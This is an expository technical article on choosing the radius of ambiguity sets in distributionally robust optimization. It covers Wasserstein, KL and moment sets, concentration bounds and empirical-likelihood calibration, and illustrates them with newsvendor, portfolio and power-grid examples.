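# Choosing the radius of ambiguity sets in distributionally robust planning

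## What is an ambiguity set, and what does its radius decide?

Distributionally robust optimization is a way of making decisions when the probabilities are themselves uncertain. The planner has data but does not know the probability distribution that produced it. The planner therefore collects the distributions that still seem possible into an *ambiguity set* and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in that set. Most ambiguity sets are centred on the best available estimate of the distribution, and the *radius* is the largest distance from that estimate that the set allows. Increasing the radius makes the planner rely less on the estimate and protects against distributions further from it, but the chosen action usually does worse if the estimate is accurate.

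The idea goes back to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before learning the demand. Scarf supposed that the seller knew only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order with the best worst-case expected profit. Rahimian and Mehrotra's *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) traces the present name to later work by Delage and Ye, and places the method between two older ones. If the ambiguity set contains only the true distribution, the method reduces to stochastic optimization, which takes the probabilities as known. It becomes robust optimization, which guards against the worst outcome regardless of its likelihood, when the set contains every distribution on the possible outcomes. Between these extremes, the plan depends on which distributions the set contains.

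### The planning problem and the optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner chooses a decision x, an outcome ξ then occurs, and the planner pays a cost h(x, ξ). The outcome may be one number, such as next month's demand, or a list of numbers, such as the returns on ten assets. Outcomes follow a true distribution P. For any distribution Q, C(x, Q) is the expected cost of decision x if outcomes followed Q. The planner wants the x that minimizes C(x, P), but does not know P and has only a sample of N independent past outcomes.

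An obvious remedy is to use the sample in place of P. The *empirical distribution*, written P̂, gives each of the N observed outcomes probability 1/N, so C(x, P̂) is the average cost that x would have had on the sample. Minimizing this average is called *sample-average approximation*. It works well when N is large, but when N is small, the expected cost of the chosen x under P tends to be higher than its sample average.

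For a decision fixed in advance, the sample mean is an unbiased estimate of the true cost because its errors average out to zero over possible samples. The estimate becomes biased when the planner picks the decision with the lowest sample mean. Suppose two actions both truly cost 10, and each sample mean is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently. Three quarters of the time, at least one action appears to cost 9, and the planner picks it. The planner's estimate of the chosen action's cost therefore averages 9.5, which is 0.5 below the true cost.

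Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the general proof in one line. Averaging over samples,

E[min over x of C(x, P̂)] ≤ min over x of E[C(x, P̂)] = min over x of C(x, P).

The inequality holds because the minimum on the left is taken separately for each sample, whereas on the right one decision has to serve for all of them. So the sample minimum is, on average, at or below the best cost achievable with full knowledge of P, while the true cost of the chosen decision is never below that best cost. The gap between the sample minimum and the true cost is the *optimizer's curse*. The option that looks best in a sample tends to disappoint, because errors in its favour are part of the reason the planner chose it. In finance this effect is called error maximization, and in machine learning it is a form of overfitting.

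Any distribution estimated from finitely many samples differs from P, however good the estimator, and past a certain point only more data will shrink the difference. The planner can still change the problem being solved.

### Planning against the worst distribution

The distributionally robust planner replaces the sample average with a worst case over the ambiguity set:

min over x of [ max over Q in the set of C(x, Q) ].

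This is the *min-max problem*, which can be read as a game in which the planner moves first and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst distribution in the set. The centre of the set is the *nominal distribution*, usually the empirical distribution P̂, though a planner who knows more might centre the set on a fitted normal distribution.

Solving the problem yields a decision, x̂, and its worst-case expected cost over the set. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, call this cost a *certificate* because the planner can report it as an upper bound on the true expected cost, C(x̂, P). The bound is guaranteed only if P lies in the set, because the certificate is the maximum of C(x̂, Q) over the distributions Q in the set.

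A planner could average over the ambiguity set instead of using the worst case in it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) explains the use of the worst case by pointing to ambiguity aversion, the preference for known risks over unknown ones. Offered a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on an urn with an unknown mixture, many people choose the known urn even though the odds of the other may be as good or better. This describes how people bet but doesn't establish how a planner should choose. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues also cites a theorem that derives the worst-case rule from conditions on how a planner ranks actions. The most important condition is that if the cost distributions possible under one action are a subset of those possible under another, the first action must rank at least as high. So an action that is sure to bring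 a bad cost distribution ranks no lower than one that might bring either that distribution or a good one. This condition already contains most of the pessimism of the worst-case rule. The more practical argument for the worst case is that it gives an upper bound on cost, which an average over the set does not.

### Wasserstein, KL and moment sets

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn the first into the second. A Wasserstein set of radius ε contains every distribution within that distance of the nominal distribution. For example, a radius of 0.5 allows all of the probability to move by 0.5, half of it by 1, or one per cent of it by 50. The radius has the same units as the outcome and can be read as the largest estimation error the planner wants to protect against. The set includes both discrete and continuous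 distributions, and these can give probability to outcomes that nobody has yet observed.

The type-p Wasserstein distance raises each travelled distance to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. Moving one per cent of the probability a distance of 50 gives a type-2 distance of 5, compared with a type-1 distance of 0.5. A type-2 set therefore allows much less probability to move to distant outcomes than a type-1 set of the same radius. From here on, "Wasserstein" without a number means type 1.

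*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy) works with ratios of probabilities. For discrete distributions,

KL(Q, P̂) = sum over outcomes of q · log(q / p̂),

where q and p̂ are the probabilities that Q and P̂ give to the outcome. It takes no account of how far apart outcomes lie. A KL set contains every Q with KL(Q, P̂) at most r. Since the divergence is infinite as soon as Q gives probability to something that P̂ rules out, a KL set around a sample contains only reweightings of that sample. *In one line: the same observed outcomes with different odds.* The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues counts this against KL sets, because the planner then ignores any disaster that has not happened yet.

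KL divergence is not symmetric, so a planner who bounds KL(P̂, Q), with the nominal distribution first, gets a different set from one who bounds KL(Q, P̂). Kuhn and colleagues call it a likelihood set in their 2024 survey. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, it contains exactly those distributions that make the observed data sufficiently likely. Suppose that half the tosses in a sample came up heads, and let Q be a coin that always lands heads. KL(Q, P̂) is log 2, about 0.69, so a KL set with a radius of 0.7 includes Q. KL(P̂, Q) is infinite, because Q could never have produced the observed tails, so no likelihood set with a finite radius includes it. Every distribution in a likelihood set must give some probability to each outcome in the sample, but it may also give some to outcomes that the sample lacks.

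A KL ball around a sample's empirical distribution contains no continuous distribution, whichever direction the divergence is measured in. If demand or asset returns vary continuously, the set contains the true distribution P with probability zero, however large its radius, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn observe.

A *moment set* contains all distributions whose mean and covariance lie within stated bounds, and its definition uses no distance between distributions. Those distributions can have very different shapes. For example, a distribution could put 99 per cent of its probability at the mean and half a per cent at each of two points, ten standard deviations above and below it. It has the same mean and variance as a bell curve, so a set that fixes only those two quantities must include both.

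Delage and Ye's moment-based ambiguity set has two size parameters instead of one radius. The first, γ₁, limits how far the mean may lie from the sample mean, measured relative to the estimated covariance. The second, γ₂, caps the spread around the sample mean at γ₂ times that covariance. Tightening them shrinks the set but never to a single distribution, because even with γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 1 it contains countless distributions of different shapes. A moment set therefore stays conservative even when data are abundant, whereas Wasserstein and KL sets shrink to the nominal distribution alone when the radius reaches zero. Moment sets are attractive because problems over them can sometimes be solved in high dimensions where the ordinary stochastic problem cannot.

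### What the worst case adds to the cost

For Wasserstein sets there is a formula that makes the effect of the radius visible. It needs the *steepness* of a decision, meaning the Lipschitz constant of its cost: the largest amount by which the cost can change per unit of change in the outcome. If the cost is convex in the outcome and the outcome can be any point in space, with no upper or lower limits, then Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that

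worst-case cost of x = sample mean of the cost of x + (steepness of x) × ε.

One half of the proof holds whether or not the cost is convex. A theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein implies that a decision's expected costs under two distributions differ by at most the steepness of the cost times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. So no distribution in the set can raise the expected cost by more than the steepness times ε.

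A small example shows the other half, that the worst case actually reaches the bound. Suppose the cost is zero for negative outcomes and equal to the outcome otherwise, so that the steepness is 1, and the whole sample sits at −5. Moving every point up by ε = 0.5 adds no cost, because the cost at −4.5 is still zero. But the opponent in the min-max game can instead move a small share δ of the probability a distance of ε/δ. The expected cost then rises by δ × (ε/δ − 5), which is ε − 5δ. As δ shrinks, the opponent puts a vanishing probability on an enormous outcome, and the increase approaches ε.

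When outcomes are bounded, the formula is an upper limit that may be loose. If outcomes in that construction cannot exceed 10, the worst case comes from moving mass from −5 to 10. This adds 10 to the cost over a distance of 15, so the worst case rises by only two thirds of ε. A cost that grows like the square of the outcome has no finite steepness, and on an unbounded space its worst case over a type-1 Wasserstein set is infinite at any positive radius.

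### Two actions and one radius

Suppose a planner has two actions whose costs meet the conditions of the formula. Action A has a sample-mean cost of 10 and a steepness of 1. Action B has a sample-mean cost of 9 and a steepness of 3, so it looks cheaper but reacts three times as strongly when outcomes move. Their worst-case costs are

A: 10 + ε  B: 9 + 3ε.

At ε = 0 the planner takes B and reports a certificate of 9. At ε = 0.25 the planner still takes B, whose certificate is 9.75, compared with 10.25 for A. The two certificates are equal at ε = 0.5, where both are 10.5. For any larger radius the planner takes A, whose certificate is 11 at ε = 1.

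In this example, the radius ε determined both the decision and the certificate. The decision depended only on whether ε was above or below 0.5, which is the gap in sample means (1) divided by the gap in steepness (2). The certificate rose with every increase in ε, even when the decision stayed the same. A planner who only needs to make the choice can therefore use a rough radius if it is well away from 0.5, but one who must report a bound needs a more precise radius.

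At radius zero the penalty vanishes, so the planner is using sample-average approximation and is again subject to the optimizer's curse. As the radius grows, steepness outweighs the sample means, until the planner picks the least steep action whatever the data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn work out this limit for an investor who weighs average loss against the average of the worst losses and cannot sell short. If the distance between outcomes is the sum of the differences in each asset's return, a portfolio's steepness is proportional to its largest holding. Equal weights make the largest holding as small as possible, so with ten assets each gets 10 per cent. The portfolio reaches equal weights at a finite radius and keeps them at all larger radii.

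For some cost functions, the radius has no influence on the decision. Suppose a newsvendor loses 1 on every unsold paper and 3 on every missed sale. Whatever the order, the steepest rate at which the loss changes with demand is 3, because large enough demand always leads to missed sales. A radius of ε therefore adds 3ε to the worst case of every order, and the order that is best on the sample stays best. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this may explain why sample-average approximation does surprisingly well on such problems. Their result assumes that outcomes are unbounded in both directions, whereas demand cannot fall below zero. The conclusion still holds in this example because the worst case pushes demand up. If unsold papers cost more than missed sales, the worst case would push demand down towards zero, and the radius could begin to affect the decision.

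### Three aims that pull the radius apart

The right ε for A and B depends on what the planner wants from the set, and people who discuss ambiguity sets often confuse three different goals.

*Coverage* is the probability, over random samples, that the set contains the true distribution P. *Reliability* is the probability, over random samples, that the certificate is at least the true expected cost of the chosen decision. *Out-of-sample cost* is that true expected cost, C(x̂, P), which the planner wants to be low. By the argument given for the certificate, reliability is at least as high as coverage. High reliability doesn't imply high coverage, because the certificate can exceed the true cost of one decision even when P lies outside the set.

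Numbers make the distance between these aims plain. Suppose that P lies at a Wasserstein distance of 2 from the sample, and that the true expected costs are 10.3 for A and 9.8 for B. For this sample:

- The set contains P only if ε is at least 2. The planner then takes A, reports a certificate of 12 or more, and pays 10.3.
- The certificate holds as soon as 9 + 3ε reaches 9.8, at ε of about 0.27. The planner takes B.
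- Out-of-sample cost is lowest at any ε below 0.5, including zero, because all of those lead to B and a cost of 9.8.

If B truly costs 11 and everything else stays the same, the planner does best with any radius above 0.5, the certificate also starts to hold at 0.5, and coverage still needs 2. The sample can't distinguish this case from the previous one, because the sample means and steepnesses are identical. In neither case does choosing between A and B require a radius close to 2. Coverage needs a larger radius because a set that contains P gives a valid bound for every decision and every cost function at once, whereas the planner has only two actions and one cost function.

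Most planners ultimately care about out-of-sample cost, but they cannot compute it because it depends on the unknown distribution P. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore pursue a more modest goal, a low certificate with high reliability. These two aims conflict, since raising the radius never lowers the certificate. In their portfolio simulations, reliability never fell as the radius grew, while out-of-sample cost improved up to a certain radius and then got worse.

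## How do concentration bounds turn a sample into a radius?

An ambiguity set contains the true distribution P when its radius is at least the distance from the sample to P. The planner cannot measure that distance without knowing P, but probability theory can limit how often it is large. An inequality that does so is a *concentration bound*. It has the form

probability that the distance between P and P̂ is ε or more ≤ f(N, ε),

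where f falls as the sample size N or the distance ε grows. The planner picks β, an acceptable probability of failure such as 0.05, sets f equal to β, and solves for ε. A set with that radius has a coverage of at least 1 − β.

The simplest case is an outcome that is either 0 or 1, such as whether a machine breaks down on a given day. The Wasserstein distance between two such distributions is the difference between their probabilities of a 1, because that much probability mass has to move a distance of 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed frequency in N observations differs from the true probability by at least ε is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this bound equal to β gives ε = √(log(2/β)/(2N)), where log is the natural logarithm. For 100 observations and β = 0.05, the radius is 0.136. A planner who saw ten breakdowns in 100 days would therefore guard against breakdown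 probabilities of up to 23.6 per cent.

### The Fournier–Guillin bound and its radius

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved bounds of this kind for outcomes that are lists of m numbers. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the version that assumes *light tails*: for some exponent a greater than 1, the expected value A of exp(‖ξ‖^a) is finite, where ‖ξ‖ is the size of the outcome. Bounded outcomes always meet this condition, and so do normally distributed ones. An exponential distribution already fails it. Under the assumption,

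probability that the distance is ε or more ≤ c₁·exp(−c₂·N·ε^max(m,2)) for ε ≤ 1,

and for ε above 1 the exponent max(m,2) changes to a. The positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on a, A and m. (The case m = 2 needs an extra logarithmic factor.) Setting the right-hand side equal to β and solving gives

ε = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂N))^(1/max(m,2)),

provided that N is at least log(c₁/β)/c₂. With fewer observations the radius exceeds 1 and the outer exponent becomes 1/a.

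Reliability follows from coverage in a few lines. If the set contains P, then P is one of the distributions over which the certificate takes its maximum, so

C(x̂, P) ≤ max over Q in the set of C(x̂, Q) = certificate.

The set contains P with probability at least 1 − β, so the certificate is at least the true expected cost with at least that probability. The optimizer's curse doesn't weaken this guarantee, even though the planner chose x̂ using the same sample, because the inequality holds for every decision at once when P is in the set. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, points out that the centre can be any nominal distribution, not just the empirical one, if the planner can bound its distance from P with the required probability.

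A planner can also make β smaller as data accumulate, for instance β = exp(−√N), and the radius still goes to zero. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that the certificate then converges to the best achievable cost if the cost is continuous in the outcome and grows at most linearly with it.

### What dimension costs

When outcomes have m > 2 dimensions, the radius shrinks with the sample size N like N^(−1/m). With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the data, so a planner with 1,000 observations would need just over a million. Halving it takes 32 times the data in five dimensions and four times in one dimension, where the radius shrinks like N^(−1/2).

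This effect comes from the geometry of the problem, so better mathematics could not remove it. Suppose that the true distribution is uniform over a cube with sides of length 1 in ten dimensions, and that the distance between two outcomes is the largest difference in any one coordinate. A cube of side 0.4 centred on a sample point has a volume of 0.4¹⁰, about one ten-thousandth, so the cubes around 1,000 sample points fill at most 10.5 per cent of the space. At least 89.5 per cent of the true probability therefore lies more than 0.2 from every observation, and the Wasserstein distance between the true and empirical distributions is at least 0.179, wherever the points fall. Fournier and Guillin use a similar argument to show that no bound valid for all distributions can shrink faster than N^(−1/m) when the dimension m exceeds 2.

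The expected distance shrinks much faster for some distributions. If P puts half its probability on each of two points, the distance shrinks like 1/√N in any number of dimensions, as in the example of the machine. A planner who knew that ten measured quantities depended on one or two underlying ones might get a similar rate, but the general formula uses only the full dimension m.

Raising the confidence level, by contrast, enlarges the radius only slightly, because β enters through its logarithm and the root of order m reduces its effect further. With m = 10, cutting the accepted probability of failure from 5 per cent to half a per cent raises the radius by at most 6 per cent. This small increase depends on the distribution having light tails. Fournier and Guillin also treat distributions with only a limited number of finite moments, where the bound has a term that falls as a power of Nε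 instead of exponentially. With four finite moments, the same tenfold cut in β multiplies the radius from that term by about 1.8.

A type-2 Wasserstein set is smaller than a type-1 set of the same radius, but it needs a larger radius for coverage. In one to three dimensions, Fournier and Guillin's bound for the type-2 distance gives a radius that shrinks like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times the data. Beyond four dimensions, the rate is the same as for type 1. Li and Mao (2022) also warn in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* that higher types exclude heavy-tailed distributions.

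### Constants, and samples too small to say anything

A rate describes how the radius changes with N. To calculate the radius itself, the planner also needs c₁ and c₂, which depend on A, a property of the unknown distribution. A is also extremely sensitive to units. With a = 2, an outcome that always equals 10 gives A = exp(100), about 10⁴³, while the same outcome recorded in units ten times as large gives A = e.

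Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn observe that one can calculate the constants from Fournier and Guillin's proof, but they are far too large. One early step multiplies the bound by a factor that equals 192 in ten dimensions, partly because the proof takes the diameter of a ten-dimensional cube of side 2 to be 64, when its Euclidean diameter is about 6.3. Loose constants matter because, in ten dimensions, offsetting a factor of 2 in the radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

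Fournier (2022) reworked these proofs in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* to get usable constants. He bounds the expected distance between the sample and P, which does not by itself give a radius. The table gives his bounds for outcomes in a cube of side 1, with distance again measured by the largest coordinate difference, and the sample sizes that follow from them. Two distributions on this cube are at most 1 apart.

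| Outcome dimensions | Bound on the expected distance | Observations before the bound falls below 1 | Observations before it falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42/N^(1/2) | 6 | 586 |
| 3 | 3.72/N^(1/3) | 52 | about 51,500 |
| 5 | 2.09/N^(1/5) | 40 | about 4 million |
| 9 | 1.82/N^(1/9) | 220 | about 219 billion |

A bound above 1 is uninformative here because the distance cannot exceed 1. A planner who used it as a radius would be doing plain robust optimization, and the sample would have no influence on the worst case.

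The bound is much weaker with Euclidean distance. For ten-dimensional outcomes in a ball of diameter 1, Fournier's best bound is 5.73/N^(1/10), which falls below the diameter only after about 38 million observations. He obtains it by multiplying the bound for the largest coordinate difference by √10, which multiplies the sample size needed for a given radius by 100,000.

To turn an expected distance into a radius, the planner adds an allowance for an unlucky sample. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that this allowance doesn't depend on dimension when outcomes are bounded. Replacing one observation changes the distance by at most D/N, where D is the greatest distance between two possible outcomes, so McDiarmid's inequality gives an allowance of D·√(log(1/β)/(2N)). For outcomes between 0 and 1, 100 observations and β = 0.05, Fournier's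 bound contributes 0.242 and the allowance 0.122. The radius is then 0.364, more than a third of the range.

Even this refined constant is loose. In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, and its expected value can be directly calculated to be at most 0.5/√N, or 0.05 with 100 observations. Using this bound would reduce the radius to 0.172.

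### Categories and the chi-square radius

When an outcome falls into one of k categories, a planner can bound the KL divergence with a classical result from statistics. The result applies to the likelihood set, which bounds KL(P̂, Q) by r and which papers on divergence sets often call a Burg-entropy set. As the sample grows, 2N·KL(P̂, P) approaches a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of k − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. So the radius for 95 per cent coverage is

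r = (95 per cent quantile of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees) / (2N).

With 30 observations and 20 categories, the quantile is 30.14 and the radius is 30.14/60, or about 0.50.

A radius of 0.50 gives a very permissive set. N·KL(P̂, Q) is the logarithm of how many times likelier the data are under P̂ than under Q, so the set includes distributions under which the sample was 3.5 million times less likely than under P̂. Some of these distributions give a probability of up to 39 per cent to a category that did not occur in the 30 observations. For someone who cared only about that category, the 95 per cent upper limit would be 9.5 per cent, because a category likelier than that would have appeared in the sample with more than 95 per cent probability. The difference arises because the set must cover all 20 probabilities at the same time. A planner who wants only a valid cost bound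 can often use a chi-square quantile with one degree of freedom, because the bound can be valid without that coverage.

The radius is also valid only asymptotically. Thirty observations over 20 categories average 1.5 per category, too few to trust the chi-square approximation. If the categories are equally likely, 2N·KL(P̂, P) averages about 22, compared with 19 for the chi-square distribution. The set therefore probably covers P less often than the nominal 95 per cent.

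Counting gives a bound that holds for every sample size. Thirty observations can spread over 20 categories in about 1.9 × 10¹³ ways, and under P each such table of counts has probability at most exp(−N·KL(P̂, P)). The probability that the divergence is at least r is therefore at most 1.9 × 10¹³ × exp(−30r). Setting this bound equal to 0.05 gives r = 1.12, more than twice the chi-square radius. With that radius, the opponent can put 67 per cent of the probability on an outcome that never appeared in the sample. The argument is crude because it adds up the same upper limit for every table, and a tighter one would give a smaller radius. Still, with so few data the planner has to choose between a radius whose coverage is approximate and one that hardly restricts the worst case.

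Reversing the divergence is worse in small samples. With 20 equally likely categories and 30 observations, about four categories never appear, so a set that bounds KL(Q, P̂) excludes P at every radius. When outcomes vary continuously, both directions have this problem. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) accepts that Burg-entropy sets may have little or no chance of containing the true distribution and justifies them in another way.

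### Confidence regions for the mean and covariance

Moment sets need bounds on the mean and the covariance only. Delage and Ye's 2010 paper obtains them by assuming that outcomes are independent and bounded. Specifically, no outcome lies more than R standard deviations from the mean, where the true covariance defines the standard deviation in each direction. Two error terms then do the work. If the planner allots half of β to each,

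u = (R²/N)·(2 + √(2·log(2/β)))²

limits the squared distance between the sample mean and the true mean, in standard deviations, and

v = (R²/√N)·(√(1 − m/R⁴) + √log(2/β))

limits the relative error of the covariance. The two size parameters of the moment set follow from them:

γ₁ = u/(1 − u − v)  γ₂ = (1 + u)/(1 − u − v).

A higher dimension m loosens the bound through R, which is at least √m. For ten independent outcomes, each uniform over an interval, R² is 30. With β = 0.05, the denominator 1 − u − v is then positive only with more than about 8,900 observations, and the theorem gives no confidence region below that number. With 100,000 observations γ₂ is 1.40, so the set still allows a spread 40 per cent above the estimated covariance. With a million, γ₂ is 1.10. The theorem needs many observations, but γ₂ approaches 1 at the rate 1/√N in any dimension, whereas the rate for the Wasserstein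 radius depends on the dimension.

Moment sets have that better rate, but they never determine the shape of the distribution. If a planner knows only the exact mean and standard deviation of demand, the worst-case probability that demand exceeds its mean by at least three standard deviations is 10 per cent, compared with 0.13 per cent for a normal distribution. More data could show clearly that demand is close to normal, and the moment set would still contain the distribution with the 10 per cent tail.

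### Why the radii come out too large

Even the smallest radius with 95 per cent coverage is often too cautious, because the certificate can hold when P lies outside the set. In the earlier example of the ten-dimensional cube with 1,000 observations, coverage requires a radius of at least 0.179. Suppose the loss from a decision is the average of the ten outcomes, which has a steepness of 1. The worst case then adds up to the full radius to the sample mean. But the standard error of that mean is about 0.003, so adding only 0.005 would give a valid bound 95 per cent of the time. The margin based on coverage is more than 35 times as large as this loss requires.

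The radius also does not depend on the observed values. It depends on N, β, m and the tail constants, as Guo notes, so a planner whose observations are tightly clustered gets the same radius as one whose observations are widely scattered. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give this as one reason not to use the theoretical radius in practice, and advise calibrating the radius on the data.

Adjusting the constants by guesswork makes the radius a heuristic choice, and *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that coverage no longer follows from such a choice. The smaller radius may well work better, but it needs some other justification.

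Duan, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Approximate AC-OPF with Wasserstein Metric*, ran into the problem when planning the operation of an electricity grid. The operator has to schedule generators before knowing how much wind and solar power will arrive, and must keep voltages and line flows within their limits with a stated probability. They began with a formula from earlier work that seems to need no unknown constants:

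ε = D·√((2/N)·log(1/β)).

D is the diameter of the support, the greatest distance between two possible outcomes, so the formula assumes that outcomes are bounded. Duan and colleagues set the bounds themselves, at ten standard deviations on either side of the sample mean. For a single variable this makes D equal to 20 standard deviations, and 100 observations then give a radius of 4.9 standard deviations. Reducing the radius to half a standard deviation would take nearly 10,000 observations. Duan and colleagues found the formula so conservative that, with a reasonable amount of data, the method had no noticeable advantage over ordinary robust optimization.

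They returned to the derivation, where √2·D replaces a smaller constant C that depends on how quickly the distribution's tails fall away, and estimated C from the sample. For normally distributed forecast errors, C is about 3 standard deviations, compared with 28 for √2·D, and the radius at 100 observations drops from 4.9 to about 0.5. Most of the original conservatism therefore came from describing the whole distribution by its most extreme conceivable outcomes. However, the new radius has a weaker guarantee because the estimate of C can be too low, which makes the radius too small. C depends on an average of exponentials of squared errors, to which large errors contribute heavily, and a small sample contains few large errors.

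This formula also calls for caution because it does not contain m. For the ten-dimensional cube, where D is 1, it gives a radius of 0.077 with 1,000 observations and β = 0.05. The true distribution is always at least 0.179 from the centre of the set, so a set meant to contain it 95 per cent of the time never does. Duan and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their control scheme reduces all the wind and solar uncertainty to one or two numbers in each constraint. In higher dimensions, a radius that shrinks like 1/√N needs a justification other than coverage.

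## Does the set have to contain the true distribution?

Concentration-based radii make the certificate valid by making the set contain the true distribution P. When outcomes vary continuously, a KL ball around a sample contains P with probability zero. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, warn that a set limited to the observed points could perform worse on new data. However, an experiment by Lam shows that a certificate can hold even when the set does not contain P.

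### A newsvendor and two radii

Lam considered a newsvendor who buys each unit for 3, sells it for 10, recovers 5 on each leftover unit and loses 4 on each unit of unmet demand. He fixed the order at 30 units, so the only unknown was the expected cost of that order. Demand followed an exponential distribution with mean 20, grouped into k possible values between 0 and 50. In each of 1,000 repetitions he drew 30 demands, built the likelihood set, and computed the lowest and highest expected cost over it. He then checked whether the true expected cost lay between the two, aiming for this to happen in 95 per cent of repetitions.

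With the chi-square radius for k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives the set a 95 per cent chance of containing the true distribution in large samples, the interval contained the true cost in 99.6 per cent of repetitions for k = 5 and in 100.0 per cent for k = 10, 15 and 20. The textbook interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample mean, contained it close to 95 per cent of the time. Lam then used the chi-square quantile with one degree of freedom, which cuts the radius from 0.50 to 0.064 for k = 20. With this radius, the interval contained the true cost about 94 to 95 per cent of the time for every k.

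By the chi-square approximation, the smaller set contains P with a probability of about 57 per cent for k = 5 and less than one in ten thousand for k = 20. When Lam repeated the experiment with continuous demand, the set had zero probability of containing P, yet the interval still contained the true cost in 91.9 per cent of repetitions with 20 observations and 94.5 per cent with 50.

### Empirical likelihood

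The explanation comes from *empirical likelihood*, a method Art Owen introduced in 1988 for finding confidence intervals without assuming a shape for the distribution. The method gives each observation i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The likelihood of the sample is the product of the weights, which is largest when every weight is 1/N. To judge whether μ could be the true expected cost, the method finds the weights with the highest likelihood among those that make the weighted average cost equal to μ. R(μ) is the ratio of that likelihood to the likelihood with equal weights.

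Owen proved that if μ is the true expected cost, and the cost has a finite variance above zero, the distribution of −2·log R(μ) approaches a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom as the sample grows. The test has one degree of freedom because it concerns one number, the expected cost, no matter how many values demand can take.

The divergence KL(P̂, w) equals −(1/N) times the sum of log(N·wᵢ), so −2·log R(μ) is at most 3.84 (the 95 per cent quantile) exactly when the KL ball of radius 3.84/(2N) contains a distribution with expected cost μ. The certificate for a decision therefore holds if the set contains some distribution that gives this decision its true expected cost, even if that distribution differs from P in every other respect.

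An approximation shows how much excess margin the larger radius adds. Over a small KL ball of radius r, the worst-case expected cost is roughly the sample mean plus √(2r) times the standard deviation of the sampled costs. If r = q/(2N), the margin is √q standard errors. With one degree of freedom, the margin is √3.84 = 1.96 standard errors, as in the textbook interval. With five categories it is 3.1 standard errors, and with twenty it is 5.5. An interval of 3.1 standard errors on either side would contain the true mean of a normal variable 99.8 per cent of the time, close to the 99.6 per cent that Lam observed.

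A planner could add 1.96 standard errors directly to the sample mean instead of using the set. Lam keeps the set because the standard deviation of the cost need not be convex in the decision, even when the cost is, so adding it can turn an easy optimization problem into a hard one. The worst-case expected cost over a KL ball stays convex when the cost is convex.

The guarantee is asymptotic, so it can fail in small samples when disasters are rare. Suppose a decision costs 1,000 with probability 1 per cent and nothing otherwise, for a true expected cost of 10. A sample of 30 has a 74 per cent chance of containing no disaster. Every reweighting of such a sample has an expected cost of zero, so the certificate is zero whatever the radius. Owen's theorem still holds, but only for samples large enough to contain several disasters, and the planner cannot tell from 30 observations without a disaster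 that the sample is too small.

### One bound for many decisions

The one-degree radius suits a decision fixed before the data arrive. A planner who compares many decisions faces the optimizer's curse, so the bound has to hold for all of them together. Lam tested this with 20 order quantities between 2.5 and 50 and found the one-degree radius too small.

Lam's remedy considers all the decisions together. For each decision x, −2·log R at the true expected cost behaves in large samples like the square of a standard normal variable G(x). The correlation between the variables for two decisions equals the correlation between their costs. Together, the squared variables form a *chi-square process*. With a radius of q/(2N), at least one bound fails when the largest G(x)² exceeds q. Lam estimates the correlations from the sample and sets q to the 95 per cent quantile of the largest G(x)².

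For an investor who splits money between two assets with uncorrelated returns and cannot sell short, q is about 5.5. The margin rises from 1.96 to 2.35 standard errors, a modest increase for covering every possible split. For mixtures of ten assets in any proportions, long or short, q is at most 18.3, the 95 per cent quantile of a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom, which gives a margin of at most 4.3 standard errors. If the family contains every possible cost function on k categories, q is the 95 per cent chi-square quantile with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The radius based on that quantile is the one needed to bound every cost at once, which for sets of this kind is equivalent to containing the true distribution.

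The table shows how often the upper bound held for all 20 orders together, as sample sizes ranged from 20 to 80.

| Quantile behind the radius | Demand in 5 categories | Continuous demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, k − 1 degrees | 98.6–99.7% | not defined |
| Chi-square, 1 degree | 88.5–90.9% | 83.9–89.5% |
| Largest value of the chi-square process | 94.7–96.0% | 93.6–96.5% |

Lam's theorem assumes that no decision in the family has a constant cost, that the costs have finite variance in a uniform sense, and that the family is not too rich. The last condition holds, for example, if changing the decision changes the cost by at most M times the size of the change, where M may depend on the outcome but has a finite second moment. The resulting margin for each decision is about √q standard errors of its own cost, so it is small for a decision whose cost varies little.

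### A Wasserstein radius aimed at the decision

Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy applied similar reasoning to Wasserstein sets. Their *robust Wasserstein profile function* gives, for each decision x, the smallest Wasserstein distance between the sample and a distribution under which x would be optimal. It is zero for the decision that is best on the sample. If the radius is at least the function's value at x*, the decision that is best under P, then the set contains a distribution that makes x* optimal. The planner does not know x*, but can estimate the distribution of the function's value at x* across samples, and uses its 95 per cent quantile as the radius.

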